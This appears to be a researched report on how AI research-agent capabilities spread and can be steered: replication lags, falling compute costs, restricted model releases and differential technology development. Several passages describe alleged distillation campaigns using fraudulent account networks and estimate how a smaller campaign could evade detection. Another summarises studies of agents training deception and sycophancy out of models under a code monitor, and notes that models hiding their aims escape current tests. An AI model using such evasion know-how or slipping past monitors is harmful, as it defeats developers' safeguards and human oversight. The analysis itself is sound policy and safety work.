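GPT-3 spread more slowly because others had to train the whole model. OpenAI described it in May 2020. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later but kept its weights private. The first equally good model with downloadable weights, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3, and researchers needed approval to download it.

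Cottier's estimates of the effort involved show how much easier the task had become:

| | GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total computing cost, with experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These figures are rough, and the estimate of GPT-3's total cost ranges from $15 million to $130 million. Cottier still considers access to computing power the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Data and ideas were much smaller obstacles, since OpenAI had published most of the ideas.

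The lack of public training code caused only short delays, about two months for a model by the volunteer group EleutherAI and two weeks for one by Meta. Developers also held back the papers on GPT-3 and Gopher, for an estimated four and nine months respectively, and Cottier thinks this slowed the spread significantly.

An open model took about nine months to pass deep research's BrowseComp score, much less time than OPT-175B took to match GPT-3. One likely reason is that the builders of research agents could start from large models that others had already paid to train.

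### Falling costs and a moving lead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability can spread while the leaders stay ahead. They write the performance p of a model as

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

where i is the money spent on computing for training. The function fₕ converts money into calculations, and fₐ converts calculations into performance. Better processors improve the first and better algorithms improve the second. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less, which they call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

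Their examples suggest how large these effects can be. The number of calculations that AI processors perform per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms for image recognition halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months. At those rates, the cost of a fixed level of performance falls over two years by a factor of

2 × 2^(24/9) ≈ 12.7

A training run that cost $10 million would then cost about $790,000, which many more organisations could afford. A leader who still spent $10 million would get a model that would have cost $127 million two years earlier. Language models may improve at a different rate. Cottier estimates that the cost of the final training run fell by a factor of about seven between GPT-3 and OPT-175B.

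Leaders also tend to raise their budgets and keep their best algorithms private, which widens the gap. But the gap narrows as performance approaches a ceiling, because the leader's extra spending then brings little benefit. The near-tie on BrowseComp at about 90% may be an example, although that ceiling could be a limit of the test rather than of research itself.

When a leading AI developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else can immediately use the model without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues call this irreversible and advise leading developers to be cautious about such releases. They also advise them to test dangerous capabilities, inform governments and prepare defences during the "critical period" before those capabilities spread.

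### What to do with the delay

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She argues against trying to indefinitely prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities, as some proposals would by tracking chips and restricting access to model weights.

Toner bases her argument on a distinction between two targets for policy. A frontier target is the most capable system at the time. Few organisations can build one, so governments can keep track of those that can. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, and restricting it gets harder every year as the cost falls. She compares this to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion.

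Research agents raise both kinds of problem. Compiling a profile of a stranger is a fixed capability, and agents that can search for the pieces are already on people's own computers. Speeding up AI research is closer to a frontier target, because a laboratory's advantage depends on having better tools than its competitors. Confinement might therefore still affect competition between laboratories long after it has stopped protecting privacy.

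Toner supports limited delays, such as the months or years between a private model and its open equivalent, if people use the time to prepare. Her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing power grid operators for AI-assisted hacking. She thought this period had already begun for known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement in the deep research system card that its models were close to helping novices create such threats.

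OpenAI published that card on 25 February 2025, and an open model passed the agent's BrowseComp score a little over eight months later. BrowseComp doesn't measure skill in biology, so that gap is only a rough guide to the length of the buffer. Eight months is enough to repair a lot of software but probably not enough to develop and stockpile new vaccines. Toner accepts that some buffers may be too short. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

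### What the successful copies leave out

Confinement may be stronger than the replications suggest. The builders were copying a product that open models were already fairly close to supporting. The general model DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had reached more than half of OpenAI's BrowseComp score. An agent that depended on a much stronger base model could take at least as long to copy as GPT-3 did.

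Failed attempts also mostly go unreported. If 20 teams try to rebuild a system and five succeed, the five publish and the other 15 may say nothing. Someone who reads only the publications then sees no failures, though the real success rate is 25%. Cottier knew of one failed attempt to replicate GPT-3, by EleutherAI, and there may have been others that nobody announced. The replications also omit the results that are hardest for outsiders to access, such as AlphaEvolve's improvements to Google's own systems.

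A delay of several months can matter a great deal when the technology changes quickly. At the 5.5-month doubling time that Mozilla estimated for closed models, a nine-month lead means handling tasks about three times as long:

2^(9/5.5) ≈ 3.1

Such a lead could be decisive for a laboratory that uses its models to build better ones. Defenders could also use the lead to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools.

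### Training on a closed model's answers

A developer can keep a model's weights secret, but customers still receive the model's answers and can train another model on them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude's answers, which they obtained through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter dated 10 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

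| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets include |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against rubrics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

Agentic reasoning, tool use and grading by rubric are also parts of training a research agent, so the claims are directly relevant to how agents spread. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any accounts Anthropic banned. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

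The numbers suggest why detection is hard. The alleged Alibaba campaign used nearly 25,000 accounts over 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June:

28,800,000 / (25,000 × 45) ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

A busy programmer could easily use Claude that much, so Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

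A campaign to train one research agent could be far smaller. The first OpenSeeker learned from 11,700 trajectories of about 47 steps each. If each step took one exchange, collecting them would take about 550,000 exchanges, or 2% of the number in the alleged Alibaba campaign. At the same daily rate per account, fewer than 500 accounts could do it in 45 days. Discarding failed attempts would raise the number of exchanges needed, but a small team could still be much harder to notice.

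The accused companies have said little in public. CNN asked the first three for comment in February, but *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) includes no reply. It also reports that DeepSeek had not responded publicly to a similar accusation from OpenAI. Alibaba had not answered a request from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the letter. That article quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress.

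On 8 September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, made similar claims in an advisory that named the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.ai. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). In July, the ministry had also said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li, who write for Global Times, say the advisory provided no evidence.

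Anthropic's February post says that network addresses, request data and observations by other companies pointed to the laboratories, and that some data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But the post includes no logs that an outsider could check, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Its further claim that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models is harder to establish, because that would require estimating how good the Chinese models would have been without Claude's answers.

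This second claim matters most for confinement. If it is right, better detection would lengthen the lag between closed and open models, but detection would change little if the Chinese laboratories could have done nearly as well without Claude. The alleged Alibaba campaign can't explain Tongyi DeepResearch, which came out seven months before the campaign began. Once an open agent exists, others can learn from it without approaching a closed company, as QUEST did from Tongyi DeepResearch.

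### Restricted releases in 2026

Companies have also begun to restrict who can use their strongest models. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and offered it first to cybersecurity organisations in its Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets the organisations, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to resell or share it. Google planned to offer the model next to paying developers and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, but gave no date.

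This arrangement is a deliberate attempt to create an adaptation buffer. According to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, early testing of Argon found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. Google says earlier leading models had missed it. Defenders could work on the flaw before the public had access to the model. Google also planned to use the testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards. The ban on resale should also make distillation harder, since the resellers that Anthropic describes would have no access to sell.

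OpenAI restricted only GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking abilities. The public version refuses requests for them, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

Governments can also impose restrictions. In *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, Kundu reports that the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models two days after the letter about Alibaba, and that Anthropic then disabled public access to both worldwide. Chen and Li later described the curbs on foreign access as temporary.

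The limits on Astra and the early access to Argon are mainly about hacking and don't single out the ability to find, compare and summarise research. OpenAI added deep research to more of its products in the same month that it limited Astra's cyber features.

### Research automation inside the laboratories

The most thoroughly confined research systems are the ones laboratories use themselves. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures.

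OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. The claim rests on the company's own measurements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

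Outsiders can't check these figures without the tasks, the records of what people and models did, and the rules for rating them. The percentage of work "led" by a model could rise because the model improved or because the laboratory gave it more of the tasks it was already good at. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment tested agents on different tasks, so it neither confirms nor refutes the companies' claims.

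Copying the systems is harder still, because outsiders lack the laboratory's private code, its past experiments and the processors needed to test ideas at full scale. A laboratory that uses an agent only internally doesn't have to reveal the agent's design, sell its outputs or announce that it exists. This secrecy keeps the agent away from malicious users but also deprives regulators and independent researchers of evidence. Pilz and colleagues' recommendation that governments require leading developers to share information is especially relevant to agents used only internally.

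### How long each form could last

The estimates below assume that no leading developer publishes an equivalent model and that nobody steals one. If either happened, the capability would immediately cease to be confined.

| What a developer or government confines | What this could achieve | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| The design | Hides an internal system from competitors | Perhaps six months, by Cottier's estimate for GPT-3; far less for an advertised product |
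| The weights | Keeps refusals, monitoring and account bans in force | About 9 months before an open model matched deep research on BrowseComp; 23 months for GPT-3 |
| The outputs | Makes distillation slower and more expensive | Unknown, since nobody has measured how much distillation shortens the lag |
| Computing power | Slows the training of new base models, but hardly affects agent training | Several years for the largest runs; less for a fixed capability, as costs may fall about tenfold in two years |
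| The strongest models | Gives defenders and the developer's own researchers first use | Months for any one capability; the lead itself could last as long as the developer keeps improving |

These measures work best together. Cottier found that it was easiest to limit the spread of GPT-3-like models when training was very expensive and nobody had published the weights. Neither condition protected OpenAI's deep research for long, because public base models gave other builders most of what they needed. Both conditions still hold for the strongest models laboratories use in their own research.

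## Can development be steered toward safer uses?

Confining a research agent delays its spread by some months. Differential development, which favours protective technologies over dangerous ones, concerns how people use that time and what they can still do afterwards.

### Changing the order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy in 2002 in *Existential Risks*, a paper on dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom argued that governments probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential, particularly if it needs no rare materials or large factories, but that they can influence how fast technologies develop and in what order. He wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place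 before many independent powers could build weapons.

A research agent fits Bostrom's description of a technology that is hard to ban. But he also wrote that advances that help attack and defence equally are neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them and gains an advantage over its enemies. When anyone can rebuild an agent, no country keeps such an advantage for long. His principle therefore gives little reason to speed up research agents in general, but a good reason to use them early on vaccines, sensors and other defences.

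In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted the idea for research policy. They look for ways to reduce a specific risk by changing when related technologies arrive. This requires foreseeing a technology's effects and being able to change its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but keeps the same categories of technology. The examples in the third column below come from *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter that co-author Anders Sandberg based partly on the 2022 paper. The last column applies the categories to research agents.

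| Category | Effect | Example | For research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm or makes a catastrophe more likely | Experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily | An agent that finds production methods for weapons |
| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Carbon capture at power plants | Refusal training |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm without changing the risky technology | Seat belts | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
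| Substitute | Gives the same benefit with less risk | Solar power | An agent that searches only medical papers |

Copying an agent affects the three protective categories differently. A user can remove a safety measure from a local copy. A substitute helps only if people prefer it, and a user who finds the medical agent too narrow can download a general one. A defence such as DNA screening works the same way whichever agent the attacker used. When anyone can rebuild an agent, there is therefore more reason to work on defences outside it.

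Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, calls his version d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin 2025, *d/acc*). He is enthusiastic about most technology but fears that badly built superintelligent AI could destroy humanity or permanently take control from it. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that he links defence and decentralisation because a decentralised society has less reason to attack others. On this view, the spread of open research agents is partly welcome because defenders no longer depend on one company.

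According to the news site Coinlive, Buterin has also proposed stronger measures: legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI, and a way to impose a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial AI hardware. Courts could hold someone liable for misusing a local copy if investigators can trace the harm. A hardware pause would do little to stop the training of new agents, because training them takes few processors.

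Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) offers the most practical advice, which is to build particular AI applications sooner than the market would. It favours tools that help people understand what is coming (such as forecasting and fact-checking), help them cooperate (such as treaty verification), or address a specific risk (such as automated AI safety research). A deep research agent is already close to the first kind. The paper also recommends preparing data, tests and user interfaces for protective uses in advance, so that these uses can begin as soon as the underlying models are good enough.

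Forethought expects that efforts to speed up development would gain only weeks or months on tools that companies already want to sell, but perhaps years on tools with less commercial appeal. It adds that a group can usually speed up a useful tool on its own, whereas delaying a harmful one may require wide agreement. But tools meant to protect people can still be dangerous. Some tools for cooperation, for example, could help a small group take and keep power.

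### Is searching a separate skill?

Sandberg thinks the strategy is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are hard to predict and often mixed. If training an agent to search also made it better at everything else, supporting research would be hard to separate from building more powerful AI.

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* reports that Tongyi Lab's agent substantially outperformed its base model on AIME25 and HMMT25, each a set of 30 problems from school mathematics competitions, and on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. However, the agent could search the web and run Python, while the base model had no tools. The lab attributes the gains to these tools, with search helping on factual questions and Python on mathematics. The agent's searches might also have turned up published solutions to the competition problems.

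Separating the skill from the tools would take four tests, with each model running both with and without tools. Suppose the results were as follows:

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 65% |
| Trained agent | 45% | 75% |

In this invented example, tools alone raise the base model's score by 25 points. Training adds 5 points without tools and 10 points with them. Tongyi Lab compared only the base model without tools and the trained model with tools, a difference of 35 points here, so we can't tell from its results how much the training contributed.

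There is better evidence that training teaches models to search well. The first DR Tulu scored much higher on Ai2's benchmarks than the Qwen model it started from, although both had search tools. The skill also transfers from one search system to another, since DR Tulu 2 trained on stored pages and then did well on the live web. It is less clear whether the skill transfers to other kinds of work. QUEST's scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam fell slightly during the training that improved its reports.

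Even so, the separation may not last, because developers don't want it to. Tongyi Lab plans an "agent foundation model" that combines reasoning, memory and autonomy for many fields, and it expects ordinary model training and agent training to merge. Anyone who wants to steer research agents should therefore probably focus on what people use them for rather than rely on keeping their skills narrow.

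### Agents that repair other models

AI safety research is one use that Forethought singles out. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* examined whether language models could help alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, as much as the models already help to build new ones. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a fuller test, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, carried out in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

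They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, invented claims and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each one, they picked a small model with public weights and had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train the problem out of it. Four agents first surveyed the published literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same steps:

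1. Read the survey, the earlier results and anything useful from a new web search.
2. Choose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, which checks that it matches the paper and breaks no rules.
4. Train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and share the result with the other agents.

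The first step is ordinary deep research, and the others resemble the open programs that improve training code. The rules barred the agents from using benchmark data or training the model on a stronger model's answers.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model behaved well in 60% of cases before training and 90% afterwards, the method closed 0.30 / 0.40 = 75% of the gap. Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five benchmarks, which the program combined with a geometric mean. If a method closed 75%, 40% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean is

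(0.75 × 0.40 × 0.05)^(1/3) ≈ 25%

An agent therefore couldn't score well by improving results on one benchmark and neglecting another. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten problems. In every case, their top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and almost always reduced the misbehaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to new tests, so a good range of tests matters.

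Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. At about $4 per agent per hour, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, excluding the cost of processors, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

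The comparison with people is weaker than these figures suggest. The researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing its result, while the agents could learn from each result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest. They suggest that people should choose the tests and refine the promising methods that agents find.

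The check for lost abilities could also miss moderate damage, because a method failed only if the whole 95% confidence interval for a score fell below the original model's score. If a model answered half the questions correctly on a 400-question benchmark, that interval would extend about 5 points either way, so a method that lowered the score by 4 points could pass.

A larger limitation is that all ten problems already had public benchmarks, which is partly why Chen and colleagues chose them. They distinguish such problems from tasks like supervising a system more capable than its supervisors, where people may not notice a wrong answer. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good experiment, and they did badly. Research agents can evidently do useful safety work when a reliable test exists, but there is much less reason to trust them without one.

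### If research tools speed up everything

The same method can serve other goals. TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) treated the August study as an early look at AI systems that train other AI systems. If the score rewarded programming skill instead of honesty, the agents would search for ways to make a model more powerful. Critics of differential development can therefore object that a better research tool helps every laboratory and every field, including the dangerous ones.

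Supporters can reply that the order of events depends on relative speed. Suppose a safety method needs six more years of work at today's pace, and the dangerous system it is meant for needs five. If research agents double the speed of both, the safety method takes 3 years and the dangerous system 2.5, so safety still comes too late. If they double the speed of safety work but make the other work only 1.5 times as fast, the times are

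6 / 2 = 3 years and 5 / 1.5 ≈ 3.3 years

and the safety method comes first. More generally, it comes first if safety work speeds up by more than 6/5 = 1.2 times as much as the other work. Forethought makes a similar argument when it says that small speed-ups could reverse the order of two capabilities.

The reply is right about the order in which defences and threats arrive, but absolute speed matters too. Parliaments, vaccine factories and safety inspections won't become twice as fast just because research does. If a defence would have arrived a year before the threat, doubling the speed of both leaves only six months to put the defence into use.

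It is also uncertain whether research agents will help capability research or safety research more. Developers can measure a language model's progress easily and automatically, for instance by how well it predicts text. Safety researchers have good tests for some known failures, but not for a model that hides its aims. Automated search may therefore favour capability work unless somebody builds better safety tests, as Forethought recommends.

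In 2002 Bostrom thought superintelligence should come early, despite its dangers, because it could help with other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. Someone who accepts that argument will worry less about a tool that speeds up AI in general. Sandberg describes a similar argument for moving cautiously but quickly, and says AI safety researchers still disagree about it.

### Training on chosen documents

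Steering has to help protective work more than other work. Developers might do this in several ways, such as choosing the documents an agent practises on. With DR-Anything, Ai2's system for building training environments, a biosecurity group could train an agent on vaccine trials and outbreak reports. Ai2 says that controlling the environment lets researchers study how to shape the agent through the environment's design.

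Anyone who copies the software can choose which documents to use with it, including a group that wants help with weapons. Choosing documents for vaccine research can make an agent more useful to vaccine researchers, but its general searching skills carry over to other subjects, so it remains useful to other people.

Private documents are harder to copy than software. Forethought suggests collecting working notes and conversations from a field, which show how researchers reached their results. A safety laboratory could train an agent on its records of failed experiments, and competitors without those records couldn't easily reproduce the agent. But other safety laboratories couldn't easily reproduce it either, so if the records contain nothing dangerous, publishing them would probably do more good.

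### Money and processors for protective fields

Sandbrink and colleagues suggest that governments, charities and companies could all consider differential development when deciding what to fund. Sandberg expects money to make the most difference in neglected fields, where early work often produces the largest gains. He cites the precedent of solar power, which people kept investing in while it was still uncompetitive. The price of panels fell by about 20% each time total shipments doubled.

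A protective project also needs only one funder. If each of ten funders has a 20% chance of supporting a project, there is an 89% chance that at least one does. The same odds make it hard for ten developers to keep a type of model private, but here they favour safety. For example, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for defensive technology inspired by Buterin's first essay, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

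Of the ways to control research AI, giving money and computing power to protective projects is weakened least by copying. Anyone can download an open agent, but they don't also get the salaries and processors that a protective project receives. Free agents also let each grant fund more work. Forethought expects the allocation of computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research, and wants company leaders and governments to reserve some of it for protective work.

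But other fields can attract money too, often much more. The researcher Michael Nielsen (2024) therefore describes the task as aligning a society's values and institutions, including the market, with differential development. A grant for pathogen detection does little to change the balance if companies can earn far more elsewhere. Sandberg adds that new money for safety usually meets less resistance than cuts to another field, but this advantage disappears when the two fields compete for a fixed budget.

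### A head start for defenders

Bostrom's principle most directly supports giving defenders a new capability before others have it. The access limits companies introduced in 2026 do this, but how long the advantage lasts depends on how quickly others copy the capability. On BrowseComp, open models' lag behind closed ones shrank from about nine months to about three.

Suppose defenders can use an agent to find and repair 10% of the remaining flaws in some software each month. By the time an open version appears, they will have repaired

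- 1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61% of the flaws after nine months;
- 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% after three months.

Copying thus weakens this method more than the others. But it also gives the tool to defenders the company left off its list of approved users, such as a small hospital. They can then repair their own systems, although attackers have the tool too.

Some defences don't require early access. Sandberg describes how the US National Security Agency, Google and others are preparing encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which could one day break almost all current encryption. They can do this without a powerful quantum computer because they know what the threat will look like. Similarly, a DNA supplier can improve its screening without waiting for the next research agent.

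### Checks built into open agents

Developers of open agents can include tools that verify citations or test the agent for unsafe behaviour. Copying helps here, because the tools spread along with the agent. Sandberg prefers protective technologies that spread easily, and warns that safety features added late often don't work. He cites the locks that the United States ordered for its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The military resented the locks, installed them slowly, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

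Citation checks are more likely to stay in use because most people want accurate reports. They would be especially valuable for agents that write long reports, since Fan and colleagues found many unsupported claims even in OpenAI's. These checks protect readers from errors, but they do little against deliberate misuse because a weapons developer also benefits from accurate citations.

Automatic safety training could address some misuse. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) released the code for an agent that reduces safety failures in language models with little human help. In their experiments, it reduced flattery, political bias and one type of jailbreak, among other problems. A university team without safety specialists could try it on a new research agent before publishing the weights. The team would still need tests for the misuse it was worried about, such as compiling profiles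 of private people. As with refusal training, a determined user could later undo the training.
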